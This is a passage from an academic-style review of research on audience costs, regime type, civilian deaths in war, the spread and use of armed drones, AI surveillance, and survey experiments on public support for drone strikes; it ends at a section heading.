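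In the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the Nile, public anger produced Britain's commitment rather than resulting from it. When the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, the public was already furious with France and ministers were pressing him to stand firm, though he was inclined to be more flexible. His decision to publish could easily be mistaken for a deliberate attempt to tie his own hands.

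Leaders also avoid the clear threats that Fearon's mechanism requires. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them room to retreat. The Eisenhower administration's promise to answer aggression at places and with means of its own choosing is a well-known example.

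Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid bluffing, so historians should find few punished bluffers. This resembles the argument that elected leaders rarely lose wars because they choose them carefully. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this reply, but they point out that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what happened to them. Their evidence suggests that audience costs are usually small. If so, audience costs give democracies little extra credibility, but also do little to push them into escalation.

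### What uncrewed force does to the mechanism

A drone strike meant to kill a particular militant usually works best without warning, so the leader has made no threat to back down from. Nearly all the research on audience costs also concerns disputes between states, not strikes on militants. The theory therefore makes no prediction for much of the drone record.

Secrecy also removes the audience. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Undeclared strikes leave a democracy's voters similarly uninformed until somebody exposes the strikes. Secrecy may even shrink a democracy's audience more than a single-party state's. Weeks notes that a leader can hardly hide a broken threat from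 regime insiders, even without a free press. Members of a politburo would probably know about a secret drone campaign, while voters would not. A democracy's remaining audience would be the few legislators whom the executive briefs.

Even when strikes or flights are public, losing a machine creates less pressure than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Wargames with military officers have produced a similar pattern. A leader who can let a loss go unanswered can leave a crisis more easily, which helps restraint, but the adversary learns less from the leader's willingness to risk the aircraft.

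Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* distinguishes two ways a visible military move might strengthen a threat. The move may tie a leader's hands by making retreat embarrassing, or it may put the state in a better position to fight. Uncrewed forces should tie a leader's hands less, since a government can withdraw them without seeming to abandon anyone. They can still improve the state's position if they carry useful weapons and can survive the other side's air defences.

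The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) that the low cost of a strike can itself make a threat credible. A threat is credible when carrying it out would leave the leader better off than backing down, which is true when V + A > C, where V is the value of striking, C its cost and A the audience cost of backing down. A smaller C can therefore make a threat credible, as Zegart argues, just as a larger A can in Fearon's argument.

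Suppose an elected leader and an autocrat would each gain 4 points from a strike and lose 10 by using soldiers. An elected leader who would lose 8 points in audience costs by backing down can make a credible threat, because 4 + 8 is more than 10. An autocrat who would lose only 2 cannot. If a drone campaign would lose them only 1 point, both could make credible threats even without audience costs, so the autocrat would gain the credibility that only the elected leader had before.

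The usual objection is that a threat reveals little when leaders lose or risk little by making it, because leaders who are not serious can make it too. A government's readiness to lose drones also does not show that it would send soldiers if the drones failed. Zegart replies that endurance matters too. A target may hope to outlast an army whose casualties turn voters against the war, but it has less reason to hope that a state will tire of a campaign that kills none of its own people. She supports the argument with a survey of foreign military officers, which is evidence of what officers find convincing but not of whether threatened governments or militias give way.

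Credible drone threats could save lives if targets conceded before any missile was fired. But a leader who can easily carry out a threat also has less reason to hesitate before making it, and a target that stands firm is then more likely to be hit.

Software that selects targets gives leaders a new excuse. A president who has threatened a strike and wants to back out could say that the targeting system no longer rates the target as reliable. New information of this kind reduced audience costs in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment. After a strike that kills the wrong people, a leader could blame a malfunction. This might calm a crisis if the adversary believed it, because an accident is not a deliberate escalation. It could also satisfy voters who care about consistency, since an accident breaks no promise. But if voters care about competence, as Duck of Minerva reports, the excuse may not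 help much, because the leader allowed the armed forces to use a faulty system.

A government could blame its software for a strike that an officer had approved, because outsiders could not check that claim from the damage alone.

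## Statistical studies of how democracies and autocracies treat civilians in war

The theories behind the democratic peace make opposite predictions about how democracies treat civilians in war. Liberal norms should lead democracies to spare them, but voters' concern for their own soldiers should lead elected leaders to shift danger from troops to civilians. Political scientists have tested both predictions on the wars of the past century, with conflicting results.

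Most of the debate goes back to four studies. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) found no link between regime type and the number of civilians a state deliberately killed. Downes, in *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), found that democracies were more likely than other states to kill civilians in very large numbers. Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that ratifying a treaty was associated with better conduct by democracies but not by other states. Eck and Hultman, in *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War* (2007), studied civil wars, and some of their estimates showed autocratic governments killing more civilians.

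| Study | Wars | What it measured | Democracies compared with other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentino, Huth and Croco | Between states, 1900–2003 | Civilians killed intentionally | No detectable difference, with or without a treaty |
| Downes | Between states, 1900–2003 | Civilians killed | More likely to kill over 50,000 |
| Morrow | Between states, 1900–1991 | Violations of the laws of war | Better after ratifying, worse without |
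| Eck and Hultman | Within states, 1989–2004 | Civilians killed directly and deliberately | Fewer killed by governments, on some measures of democracy |

### Counting the dead in wars between states

Valentino, Huth and Croco estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally. They related that number to the state's Polity score, its treaty commitments, ethnic and religious differences between the enemies, relative military strength, the length of the war and the way each side fought. They measured the way a state fought by the share of the war it spent on attrition or guerrilla warfare. The Boers, for example, fought Britain as guerrillas for about 70 per cent of the war of 1899 to 1902.

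Regime type did not explain which states killed more civilians. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that had not, even when the members were democracies or both sides had joined. States killed significantly more in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and long wars, and when they had expansive war aims. The three scholars argue that states kill enemy civilians for strategic reasons, when they think it will force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production. The results held when the scholars left out the two world wars.

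Regime type could still matter through the variables these studies held constant. If elected leaders chose short wars, and short wars kill fewer civilians, then comparing wars of equal length would hide a benefit of democracy. Downes tested this idea and rejected it because he did not find that democracies pick easy wars that they win quickly with few civilian deaths.

His own main result is that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. He and Valentino's team studied wars from the same period, and part of their disagreement may come from how they measured deaths. Suppose ten autocracies each kill 10,000 civilians, while eight of ten democracies kill none and the other two kill 60,000 each. Only the two democracies pass the 50,000 threshold, so democracies look more dangerous. Valentino's team analysed the logarithm of deaths, a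 scale on which 60,000 is only a little above 10,000 but far above zero. On that scale, the same ten democracies would look far more restrained on average.

Valentino's team had already compared their results with those of an earlier article, Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006). They could not identify exactly why the results differed, but they suggested some possible reasons. Downes recorded only whether a state had targeted civilians, while they counted the dead, and he excluded states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. Both sides' choices are defensible, which is a reason not to put much weight on either result alone.

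### Why elections can turn leaders against civilians

Downes's 2006 article covers wars from 1816 to 2003 and identifies two situations in which states target civilians, conquest and desperation. A state that wants to annex territory may kill or drive out the people living there, because they could threaten its army now and rebel later. In a long war of attrition with heavy losses, a state becomes anxious to win and to save its own soldiers' lives, and attacking civilians seems to offer a way to keep fighting with fewer casualties. His main example of desperation is the blockade that Britain's elected government imposed on Germany in the First World War, which starved German civilians.

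Elections can make leaders more desperate, because an elected leader has more to lose than an autocrat when soldiers die without progress. The concern for casualties that discourages a democracy from starting a war can therefore push it towards bombing or starving cities once the war has stalled.

Suppose a blockade of enemy cities would end a deadlocked war early and save 20,000 of the attacker's soldiers. An elected leader loses 1 point for every thousand soldiers who die, and an autocrat loses 0.2. The elected leader also cares more about enemy civilians, and would lose 10 points for the civilians the blockade kills, compared with 5 for the autocrat. The elected leader would gain 20 points and lose 10, and so would order the blockade, while the autocrat would gain 4 and lose 5, and so would not. If the blockade would save only 2,000 soldiers, the elected leader would gain 2 points and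 lose 10, and neither leader would order it.

Downes found that democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and that in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies, perhaps more. In this account democracies can be humane in most wars and terrible in a few, which is the pattern the 50,000 threshold captures. Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* applies the same reasoning to the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Civilians died in both, but the attackers did not aim to kill them. Downes thinks that quick victories over much weaker enemies allowed democracies to keep to their norms, and he doubts that this restraint would survive a war against a stronger opponent.

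On this view, democracies do prefer to spare civilians, but that preference gives way when their own losses mount. The 2007 article gives only qualified support to the idea that accountability to voters drives the killing, because it did not confirm other predictions of the same theory. The British blockade shows that this mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

### Does democracy matter, or does the treaty?

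Morrow instead studied whether states followed the laws of war. The fullest account of the data is in Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. For every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War, he and his assistants paired each state with each enemy it fought. They then judged its conduct towards that enemy on nine issues, including aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians and prisoners of war. He analysed one of the nine, the declaration of war, separately. They scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with real evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

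Ratification alone seems to make no difference to compliance. States that had ratified the latest treaty on an issue complied fully in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for states that had not. Ratification predicts conduct only when regime type is taken into account. Morrow's technical supplement defines a democracy as a state that scores at least 7 on the Polity scale, and reports very similar results with a cut-off of 6. Democracies that had ratified committed fewer and lesser violations than democracies that had not, which had the worst record of any group. Among other states, ratification made little difference unless the enemy had also ratified.

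Morrow found that treaty commitments change the conduct of democracies but not of other states. This differs from a pure regime effect, in which democracies behave better because they are democracies, whatever they have signed, and from a pure treaty effect, in which the commitment changes conduct in any state. He concluded that democracies do not follow general norms of humane conduct out of a sense of moral duty. Two explanations fit the pattern about equally well. Voters may punish leaders who break a public promise, much as in the theory of audience costs, or states governed by law at home may take legal promises seriously.

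With a pattern like this, the average difference between regimes depends on how often democracies have ratified the treaties. Suppose democracies commit serious violations in 20 per cent of cases when they have ratified and 50 per cent when they have not, and autocracies do so in 35 per cent either way. If democracies have ratified in half of all cases, their average is also 35 per cent and regime type looks irrelevant. If they have ratified in four-fifths, their average falls to 26 per cent and they look better than autocracies. If they have ratified in one-fifth, it rises to 44 per cent and they look worse.

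That may explain some of the conflict between studies, but not all of it, because Valentino's team found that democratic members of the conventions also killed no fewer civilians. The different outcome measures probably explain more. Morrow's model estimates one effect of ratification across all eight remaining issues, so better treatment of prisoners or the wounded could produce that effect even if civilians were treated no better. States of every kind also complied worst on the treatment of civilians. And because Morrow's scale combines the seriousness of violations with their frequency, a state whose major violations were rare is rated "high compliance", however many people each one killed. A democracy could therefore do well on Morrow's measure and badly on Downes's in the same war.

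It is also unclear whether ratification causes democracies to behave better. States choose whether to ratify, and a democracy that expects to break a rule may stay out of the treaty. Ratification would then show which democracies intend to behave well without making any of them behave better. Morrow himself describes ratification as a signal of intent. Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect because, as the political scientist Beth Simmons points out, states may adopt its norms without ratifying it. These data can't settle how much ratification changes behavior, since no government ratified at random.

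### What the enemy does

By reciprocity, Morrow means that each side answers the other's violations with violations of the same kind, and that the prospect of such retaliation deters both. The two enemies had the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 cases, and were within one level of each other in more than nine cases out of ten. After one side's first violation, the chance that the other would commit one within five days was almost five in six.

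Two armies might also behave alike because they are fighting in the same brutal war, so Morrow controlled for the war's intensity. He also re-estimated the effect using only the part of the enemy's conduct that outside factors could predict. He still found reciprocity after both checks. When both sides had ratified the treaty, reciprocal responses were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than otherwise, for democracies and other states alike. In that case, facing a fully compliant enemy rather than a wholly non-compliant one changed a state's conduct by about one level on the four-level scale, which was more than the restraint shown by a democracy that had ratified. The enemy's behaviour and treaty commitments therefore predicted a state's conduct better than the state's own form of government did.

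The worst combined record came from wars in which only one side had ratified the relevant treaty. When that side was a democracy, it tended to hold back even as its enemy broke the rules, and the enemy had less to fear. This last comparison rests on few cases, and most of its differences were not statistically significant. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a survey experiment by Chilton, gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

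The formal law has moved away from reciprocity. Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, describes how states meeting after the Second World War removed explicit forms of reciprocity from the rules, including the clause under which a convention applied only if every belligerent had joined it. A state must now keep the Geneva Conventions whatever its enemy does. Morrow's evidence suggests that, in practice, states' compliance often depended on whether their enemy complied.

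### Deliberate killing in civil wars

Most wars since 1989 have been fought inside states. Eck and Hultman built the first annual counts of civilians whom governments and rebel groups killed directly and deliberately in those wars. They call these killings one-sided violence. The counts exclude civilians killed in crossfire or because they were near a target.

When governments and rebels were analysed together, both autocracy and democracy were associated with more killing of civilians than mixed regimes were. The estimate for governments alone, based on 426 yearly observations, implies that autocracies killed about three times as many civilians as mixed regimes, while democracies killed about as many as mixed regimes did. Rebels accounted for the additional killing in democracies.

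These results depend on the cut-offs between regime types, which came from earlier research on genocide. In an appendix, Eck and Hultman instead used the cut-offs of −6 and +6 that Polity's makers suggest, and neither the differences among governments nor the extra killing by rebels in democracies remained statistically significant. When they used the whole Polity scale, more democratic governments did kill fewer people, with a government at +6 estimated to kill about 64 per cent fewer than one at −6. That is the best statistical evidence here of a regime effect on deliberate killing, but it concerns how governments treat people inside their own borders, many of whom can vote.

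The main models also exclude Rwanda in 1994 as an outlier. Adding that one observation raises the estimated gap between autocratic and mixed governments from threefold to about seventy-five-fold. The larger figure should not be read as a measure of autocracy in general, but genocide is not a measurement error, and any average that excludes it understates the worst that governments have done.

### The democracies that are watching

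A state's treatment of civilians in war may depend less on its own regime than on the other states it has ties with. Prorok and Appel (2014), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, argue that states at war obey the ban on targeting civilians when they expect other countries, particularly democracies, to punish them for breaking it. Appel and Prorok (2019), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, emphasize third parties' treaties rather than their form of government. They predict that a state will expect punishment and kill fewer civilians when the countries that dominate its alliances and trade have ratified treaties against targeting noncombatants.

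If they are right, some of what looks like an effect of regime type comes from a state's allies and trading partners. Democracies tend to ally and trade with other democracies, so a study that records only the belligerent's own regime could conclude that its elections produced restraint that its partners imposed. An autocracy that depends on such partners would also have reason to hold back. One can infer that a very powerful democracy might have less reason to do so, since its allies need it more than it needs them and would harm themselves by punishing it. This inference matters here because much of the evidence on drone use comes from the United States.

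### From bomber fleets to remote strikes

Morrow warns against extrapolating these patterns to newer conflicts without asking what has changed. For armed drones, a good deal has.

The outcomes these studies measure are a poor fit for judging the use of autonomous systems. A crew that fires at a militant and also kills four relatives has not killed civilians deliberately, as Valentino's team or Eck and Hultman define it. Their counts would omit these deaths and those of people whom targeting software had wrongly labelled as fighters. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *UCDP One-sided Violence Dataset*, the continuing version of such counts, also includes only governments and groups that deliberately kill at least 25 civilians. A campaign of single strikes against militants would normally fall far short of Downes's threshold of 50,000. Three of the four studies also cover only wars between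 states, whereas many drone strikes have hit armed groups on another state's territory.

Desperation should also be rarer. A government that loses no soldiers in a remote campaign has little reason to attack civilians to save its troops. When democracies do send troops, most now send volunteers, and Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript armies. By Downes's logic, both changes should have made democracies less likely to attack civilians. But he found no sign that democracies killed fewer civilians in more recent wars, and a long war between states that both have drones could still cause heavy losses and tempt governments to attack civilians.

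Reciprocity gives the least protection to the targets of drone strikes. Morrow lists the cases in which one side respected a rule while its enemy broke it badly. Five concern aerial bombing, and in four of those the offender was a democracy or a coalition led by democracies: the Western Allies against Italy in the Second World War, the United Nations in Korea, the United States and its allies in Vietnam, and Israel against Syria in 1982. The fifth offender was Italy in Ethiopia. The bombed side had little or no means of hitting back in kind, and a militia facing drone strikes is in much the same position. Its attacks on other targets would probably not deter strikes through reciprocity either, since Morrow found little evidence that belligerents answer a violation on one issue with a violation on another.

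Bombing also accounts for much of the damage done by the democracies Morrow classes as not having ratified a treaty. He counts no treaty on aerial bombing as ever having entered into force, and excluding bombing shrinks the gap between ratifying and non-ratifying democracies by about a third. Armed drones and autonomous weapons likewise have no dedicated treaty, though the general rules protecting civilians apply to them. If the pattern holds, democracy will not substitute for a treaty commitment, but it might make one more effective once a government has accepted it. This is the most useful inference the statistics offer about new weapons, but it still relies on an analogy with bombers.

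The chain of command is a more hopeful difference. Morrow found that states complied best where soldiers could do little harm on their own initiative, as with poison gas, where a commander has to issue the shells, unlike the shooting of prisoners, which any soldier with a rifle can do. A drone strike normally involves officers, lawyers and recorded video, so undisciplined individuals should commit fewer crimes with drones. The remaining violations would more often be state policy, and those were worse on average. Nearly three-fifths of the violations that Morrow traced to a state decision fell in the bottom two levels, compared with a third of those by individuals.

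Greater military capacity does not reliably protect civilians either. Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, calls it a double-edged sword. Weak armies endanger civilians because they lose control of their soldiers, make them desperate and cannot identify their enemies. Strong armies avoid these problems, but their strength does not protect civilians if the government sees an advantage in harming them. By the same reasoning, better sensors and software would help civilians only under a government that wanted to spare them.

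Morrow argues that reciprocity breaks down when a state cannot tell whether an enemy's violation was ordered or was the act of a few soldiers. Drones reduced this problem, but autonomous weapons could bring it back. If a machine mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the state that was attacked faces the same doubt and may retaliate for an attack that nobody on the other side decided to make.

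## Statistical studies of which governments acquire and use armed drones

Much of the statistical work on drones concerns ownership, because a government can refrain from using an armed drone only if it has one. Sauer and Schörnig took a list of 34 owners of larger military drones in 2011 from *The Military Balance*, a yearly inventory of the world's armed forces. Of these, 24 were democracies, scoring +6 or higher on the Polity scale. Sauer and Schörnig saw this as a sign that drones have a special appeal for democracies.

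Wealth alone could explain the 2011 count, since most rich states are democracies and advanced aircraft are expensive. In the invented example below, half of rich states and a tenth of poorer ones buy drones, regardless of their form of government.

| | Rich states | Rich owners | Poorer states | Poorer owners | All owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 40 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| Other states | 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

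Democracies make up 24 of the 34 owners, as they did in 2011, although regime type had no influence on any purchase.

Sauer and Schörnig reply that even a rich state has a limited budget and must choose what to buy. In 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were slower and easier to detect. An army that always bought the most advanced machine would have kept the helicopter, which suggests that something besides money and technology shaped the decision. But a rich autocracy might have made the same choice.

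The 2011 count also has little bearing on lethal force, because most of the 34 countries flew unarmed drones. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020).

### How the democratic lead disappeared

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to compare two kinds of explanation, a state's interest in having drones and its capacity to get them. States with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, which differs from the pattern the 2011 count suggests.

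Statistical tests can easily miss a U-shaped pattern like this. If 20 per cent of democracies, 20 per cent of autocracies and 5 per cent of mixed regimes had armed programmes, a test for a steady rise along the Polity scale could find no trend. A comparison of democracies with all other states would make democracies look more likely to have such programmes, because the mixed regimes would pull down the average for the rest. The pattern also depends on where researchers draw the lines between regimes, as Eck and Hultman's results on civilian killing did.

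Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which states pursued armed drones and which obtained them from 1994 to 2019. They found no significant effect of regime type from 1994 to 2010. That is weak evidence that regimes behaved alike, because only three states had obtained armed drones by then, too few for a statistical test to show much. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue and to obtain armed drones.

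A 2020 article by three researchers, republished in the magazine Majalla, reports that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to do so. *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, published by ThePrint, reports that non-democracies were a little over four times as likely to pursue them. If both figures hold, non-democracies that tried to get armed drones succeeded about twice as often as democracies that tried.

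Horowitz and his co-authors attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. The United States had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that discourages exports of missiles able to carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. The agreement also covered drones, which in 1987 were mostly one-way machines for testing missile accuracy or for short surveillance flights, so it restricted American sales of the Predator and Reaper decades later. China never joined, and it says the drones it exports fall just below the limits. Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies at the time. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years.

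Sauer and Schörnig partly anticipated this when they warned that rivals could copy drones cheaply. They argued that authoritarian states find it easier to pour resources into a proven design. By 2010, China was already showing about 25 models at arms fairs.

The timing fits the explanation, but China's arrival as a supplier was not the only change in 2011. Uprisings across the Arab world that year gave many autocrats new reasons to want aircraft for use against armed opponents at home, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt all bought from China. The gap between autocracies and democracies in seeking armed drones could reflect this new demand as well as easier supply, but the gap in obtaining them is harder to explain without easier supply.

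If supply matters this much, the gap between regimes should change when the sellers do, and the sellers have changed since the study ended. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had become the largest supplier. Of the 69 sales of armed drones that China, Turkey and the United States made from 2018 onwards, Turkey accounted for 65 per cent, China for 26 per cent and the United States for 8 per cent. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 agreement to make American sales easier. Horowitz and his co-authors expected this to erode the non-democratic lead, but the United States still exported few armed drones. Whether non-democracies have kept their lead probably depends more on which countries Turkey has supplied than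 on American sales.

### Saving soldiers or doing without them

Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies want armed drones for different reasons. Democracies want them because they spare soldiers' lives, the reason Sauer and Schörnig gave. Fuhrmann described the autocrat's reasons in *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an interview with CISAC, a Stanford security centre. Drones give a leader more centralised control over force, which appeals to a leader who distrusts the army. They may also help the leader control or repress the population at home.

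Such a leader has good reason to distrust pilots. A pilot ordered to fire on a crowd can refuse, fly to another country or bomb the palace instead. A drone crew works from a ground station, where loyal guards can watch it.

Each remotely controlled drone still depends on many people, any of whom might refuse orders or leak information. Software that does their work would reduce that number. Horowitz argued in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) that autocrats may want AI weapons more than elected leaders do, and that a debate confined to wealthy democracies could miss this.

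If a strike on protesters needs ten people to cooperate, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it, the strike goes ahead about 60 per cent of the time. If software reduces the ten people to two, it goes ahead about 90 per cent of the time. An elected leader who wants to protect soldiers gains much less from this reduction, because remote control has already taken the crew out of danger. For a democracy, autonomy mostly adds speed and lowers the wage bill.

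A weakness of this argument is that a leader who fears the army must also fear whoever controls the software, and two people can organise a plot more easily than a regiment can. A buyer would also struggle to check what a foreign supplier had left in the code. The most suspicious autocrats might therefore prefer a large army whose soldiers spy on one another.

If distrust of soldiers drives demand, rulers who depend least on institutions should buy the most drones. Büyüksavaş's master's thesis, *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2021), compared the trade in armed drones across types of authoritarian regime and found no statistically significant difference, but it found some evidence of a difference between levels of democracy. The data are too poor to settle the matter. They come from a United Nations register in which governments report their own imports and exports, so they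 omit drones that states build for themselves, and buyers and sellers often report different figures for the same trade.

### AI surveillance as a comparison

Liberal democracies used AI surveillance at a higher rate than any other type of regime, according to an index of governments in Feldstein (2019), *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If autocrats wanted AI chiefly to control people, we would expect autocracies to have the highest rate. Feldstein called regime type "a poor predictor" of adoption. Military spending was a better predictor. According to *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, a summary of the report, 40 of the 50 largest military spenders in 2018 had the technology, including poorer states such as Pakistan and Oman.

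This may overstate how far democracies lead, because the index draws on public records and press reports, which reveal less about closed states. The index also does not distinguish lawful public safety tools from spying on political opponents, as Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out. A city that uses software to find stolen cars therefore counts the same as a government that uses it to find dissidents.

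The contrast between surveillance tools and armed drones supports the supply explanation. Chinese, Japanese and American firms all sold surveillance tools, and regime type did little to predict which governments had them. The main Western supplier of armed drones restricted its sales while China sold them, and regime type became a strong predictor of who had them.

Governments may differ less in how they use such systems than in their constitutions. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, among them American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans, Israel's Lavender and a Chinese policing platform. They found the same features that make abuse possible in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, including weak rules against misuse and staff who ignored the safeguards meant to keep a human in charge. They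 had expected these features to vary significantly between regimes. The six systems were chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English, so the study shows that a democracy can have these features but not how common they are in either group.

Counting the owners of military AI may be impossible. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a particular weapon. A researcher can list the states that own Reaper drones, but a list of states with military AI would soon include almost every state, as would a list of states whose armies use engines.

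### Owning a drone and firing it

Far fewer studies track both whether governments acquire armed drones and whether they use them. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, built a dataset of 18 countries from 2001 to 2019 that separates obtaining armed drones from conducting strikes. They found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. This gives governments a reason to strike, but it does not show whether democracies strike less often or more carefully.

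Not every state that acquires armed drones uses them. When Fuhrmann gave his Stanford interview, almost a dozen countries reportedly had armed drones, and he and his co-authors named six that had used them in combat: Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia had armed drones but were not on the list. The 2020 article by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann added Turkey, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

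Drone use also varied within one country. The United States carried out about 50 counterterrorism drone strikes from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014, a twelvefold rise in the yearly rate with no change in its form of government.

*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites more recent figures from ACLED, a project that records violent events in conflicts around the world. They show that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, while the number of non-state groups that launched a drone attack rose from 6 to 91. The United States caused the vast majority of deaths from drone strikes between 2009 and 2018, but only 16 per cent of them in 2021. For most of the period that the ownership studies cover, a comparison of strikes by democracies and autocracies would mostly have compared the United States with everyone else. The newer figures allow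 a broader comparison, but they cannot simply extend the older series, because rebels often convert cheap commercial drones that the ownership studies leave out.

Data on which states own armed drones don't show which states use them with restraint. For example, if five democracies and sixteen autocracies own armed drones, and four states in each group carry out strikes, then 80 percent of the democracies with drones use them for strikes, compared with 25 percent of the autocracies. A researcher who saw only the ownership figures would think the autocracies were the danger.

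Even the share of owners that strike would be a poor measure. Horowitz and his co-authors found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, and a government that buys drones for status may never fire them. Terrorism makes a state more likely to buy drones and also gives it targets, so an owner that never strikes may have no enemy within range. Other owners strike through forces they supply. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report that in Sudan's civil war, the United Arab Emirates supplied Chinese-made drones to the rebel Rapid Support Forces, and Egypt sent Turkish ones to the army.

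Sellers can also restrain buyers. An American policy of 2015 required foreign buyers to follow international law and barred them from using drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. The United States could enforce these terms by withholding spare parts and ammunition. China attached fewer conditions to its sales. If democratic buyers used their drones more carefully than autocratic ones, the terms of sale might explain the difference just as well as elections could. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare democracies and autocracies that bought from the same seller, but only two of China's eleven buyers were democracies at the time.

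## Surveys, experiments and wargames on drones and autonomous weapons

The argument that democracies use armed drones responsibly depends on voters learning what a strike did, disapproving if it was careless, and making leaders fear their disapproval. Researchers can use survey experiments, like those on audience costs, to test whether voters disapprove of careless strikes.

### The facts that ordinary polls leave out

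American polls showed consistently high support for drone strikes between 2011 and 2014, but pollsters typically asked about killing suspected terrorists and did not mention civilians. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, suspected that this wording inflated support and described her test of the idea in Good Authority. About 52 per cent of respondents supported strikes when they read nothing about possible harm to non-combatants. Support fell to between 27 and 29 per cent among those who read that the targets might not be fighters or that the strikes might kill civilians. Doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes made no clear difference.

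*International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016) tested whether critics could change people's minds about drone strikes. Kreps and Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013, and they also describe the study in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Some respondents first read an argument for drone strikes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers. Others read a criticism from the United Nations or a human rights group. The arguments concerned military effectiveness, the sovereignty of the country being struck, or the protection of civilians.

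The government's arguments had little effect. Criticism based on sovereignty or civilian protection lowered approval by 6 to 8 percentage points, and criticism of the strikes' effectiveness lowered it by about half as much. These drops are much smaller than the one Kreps found in the other experiment, perhaps because respondents can dismiss a critic's claim more easily than a fact stated in the question. The OpenGlobalRights article *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* points out that Kreps and Wallace did not ask whether voters would still prefer drones to the alternatives.

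*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) compared support for attacks by drones and by paratroopers in four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Respondents read a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen and rated the plan from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.77 for paratroopers, 4.00 for drones, and 4.06 for drones when the story added that they would put none of the country's own personnel at risk. A reminder that drone strikes had often killed civilians lowered support by about 0.6 points, estimated from the standardised effect size.

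This is some evidence against the theory that, by protecting soldiers, drones make it easier for democratic leaders to use force. Respondents rated the risk to their own troops about a point lower on a seven-point scale when drones were used, but this barely changed their support for the attack. Civilian deaths affected support more. The three scholars suggest that concern about military casualties may be especially strong in the United States because of Vietnam and the wars since. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes three experiments from August 2014 that are consistent with this. Americans read about a Taliban target in an Afghan village, and their answers showed more commitment to American interests and soldiers' lives than to human rights.

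### Approval from allies and the United Nations

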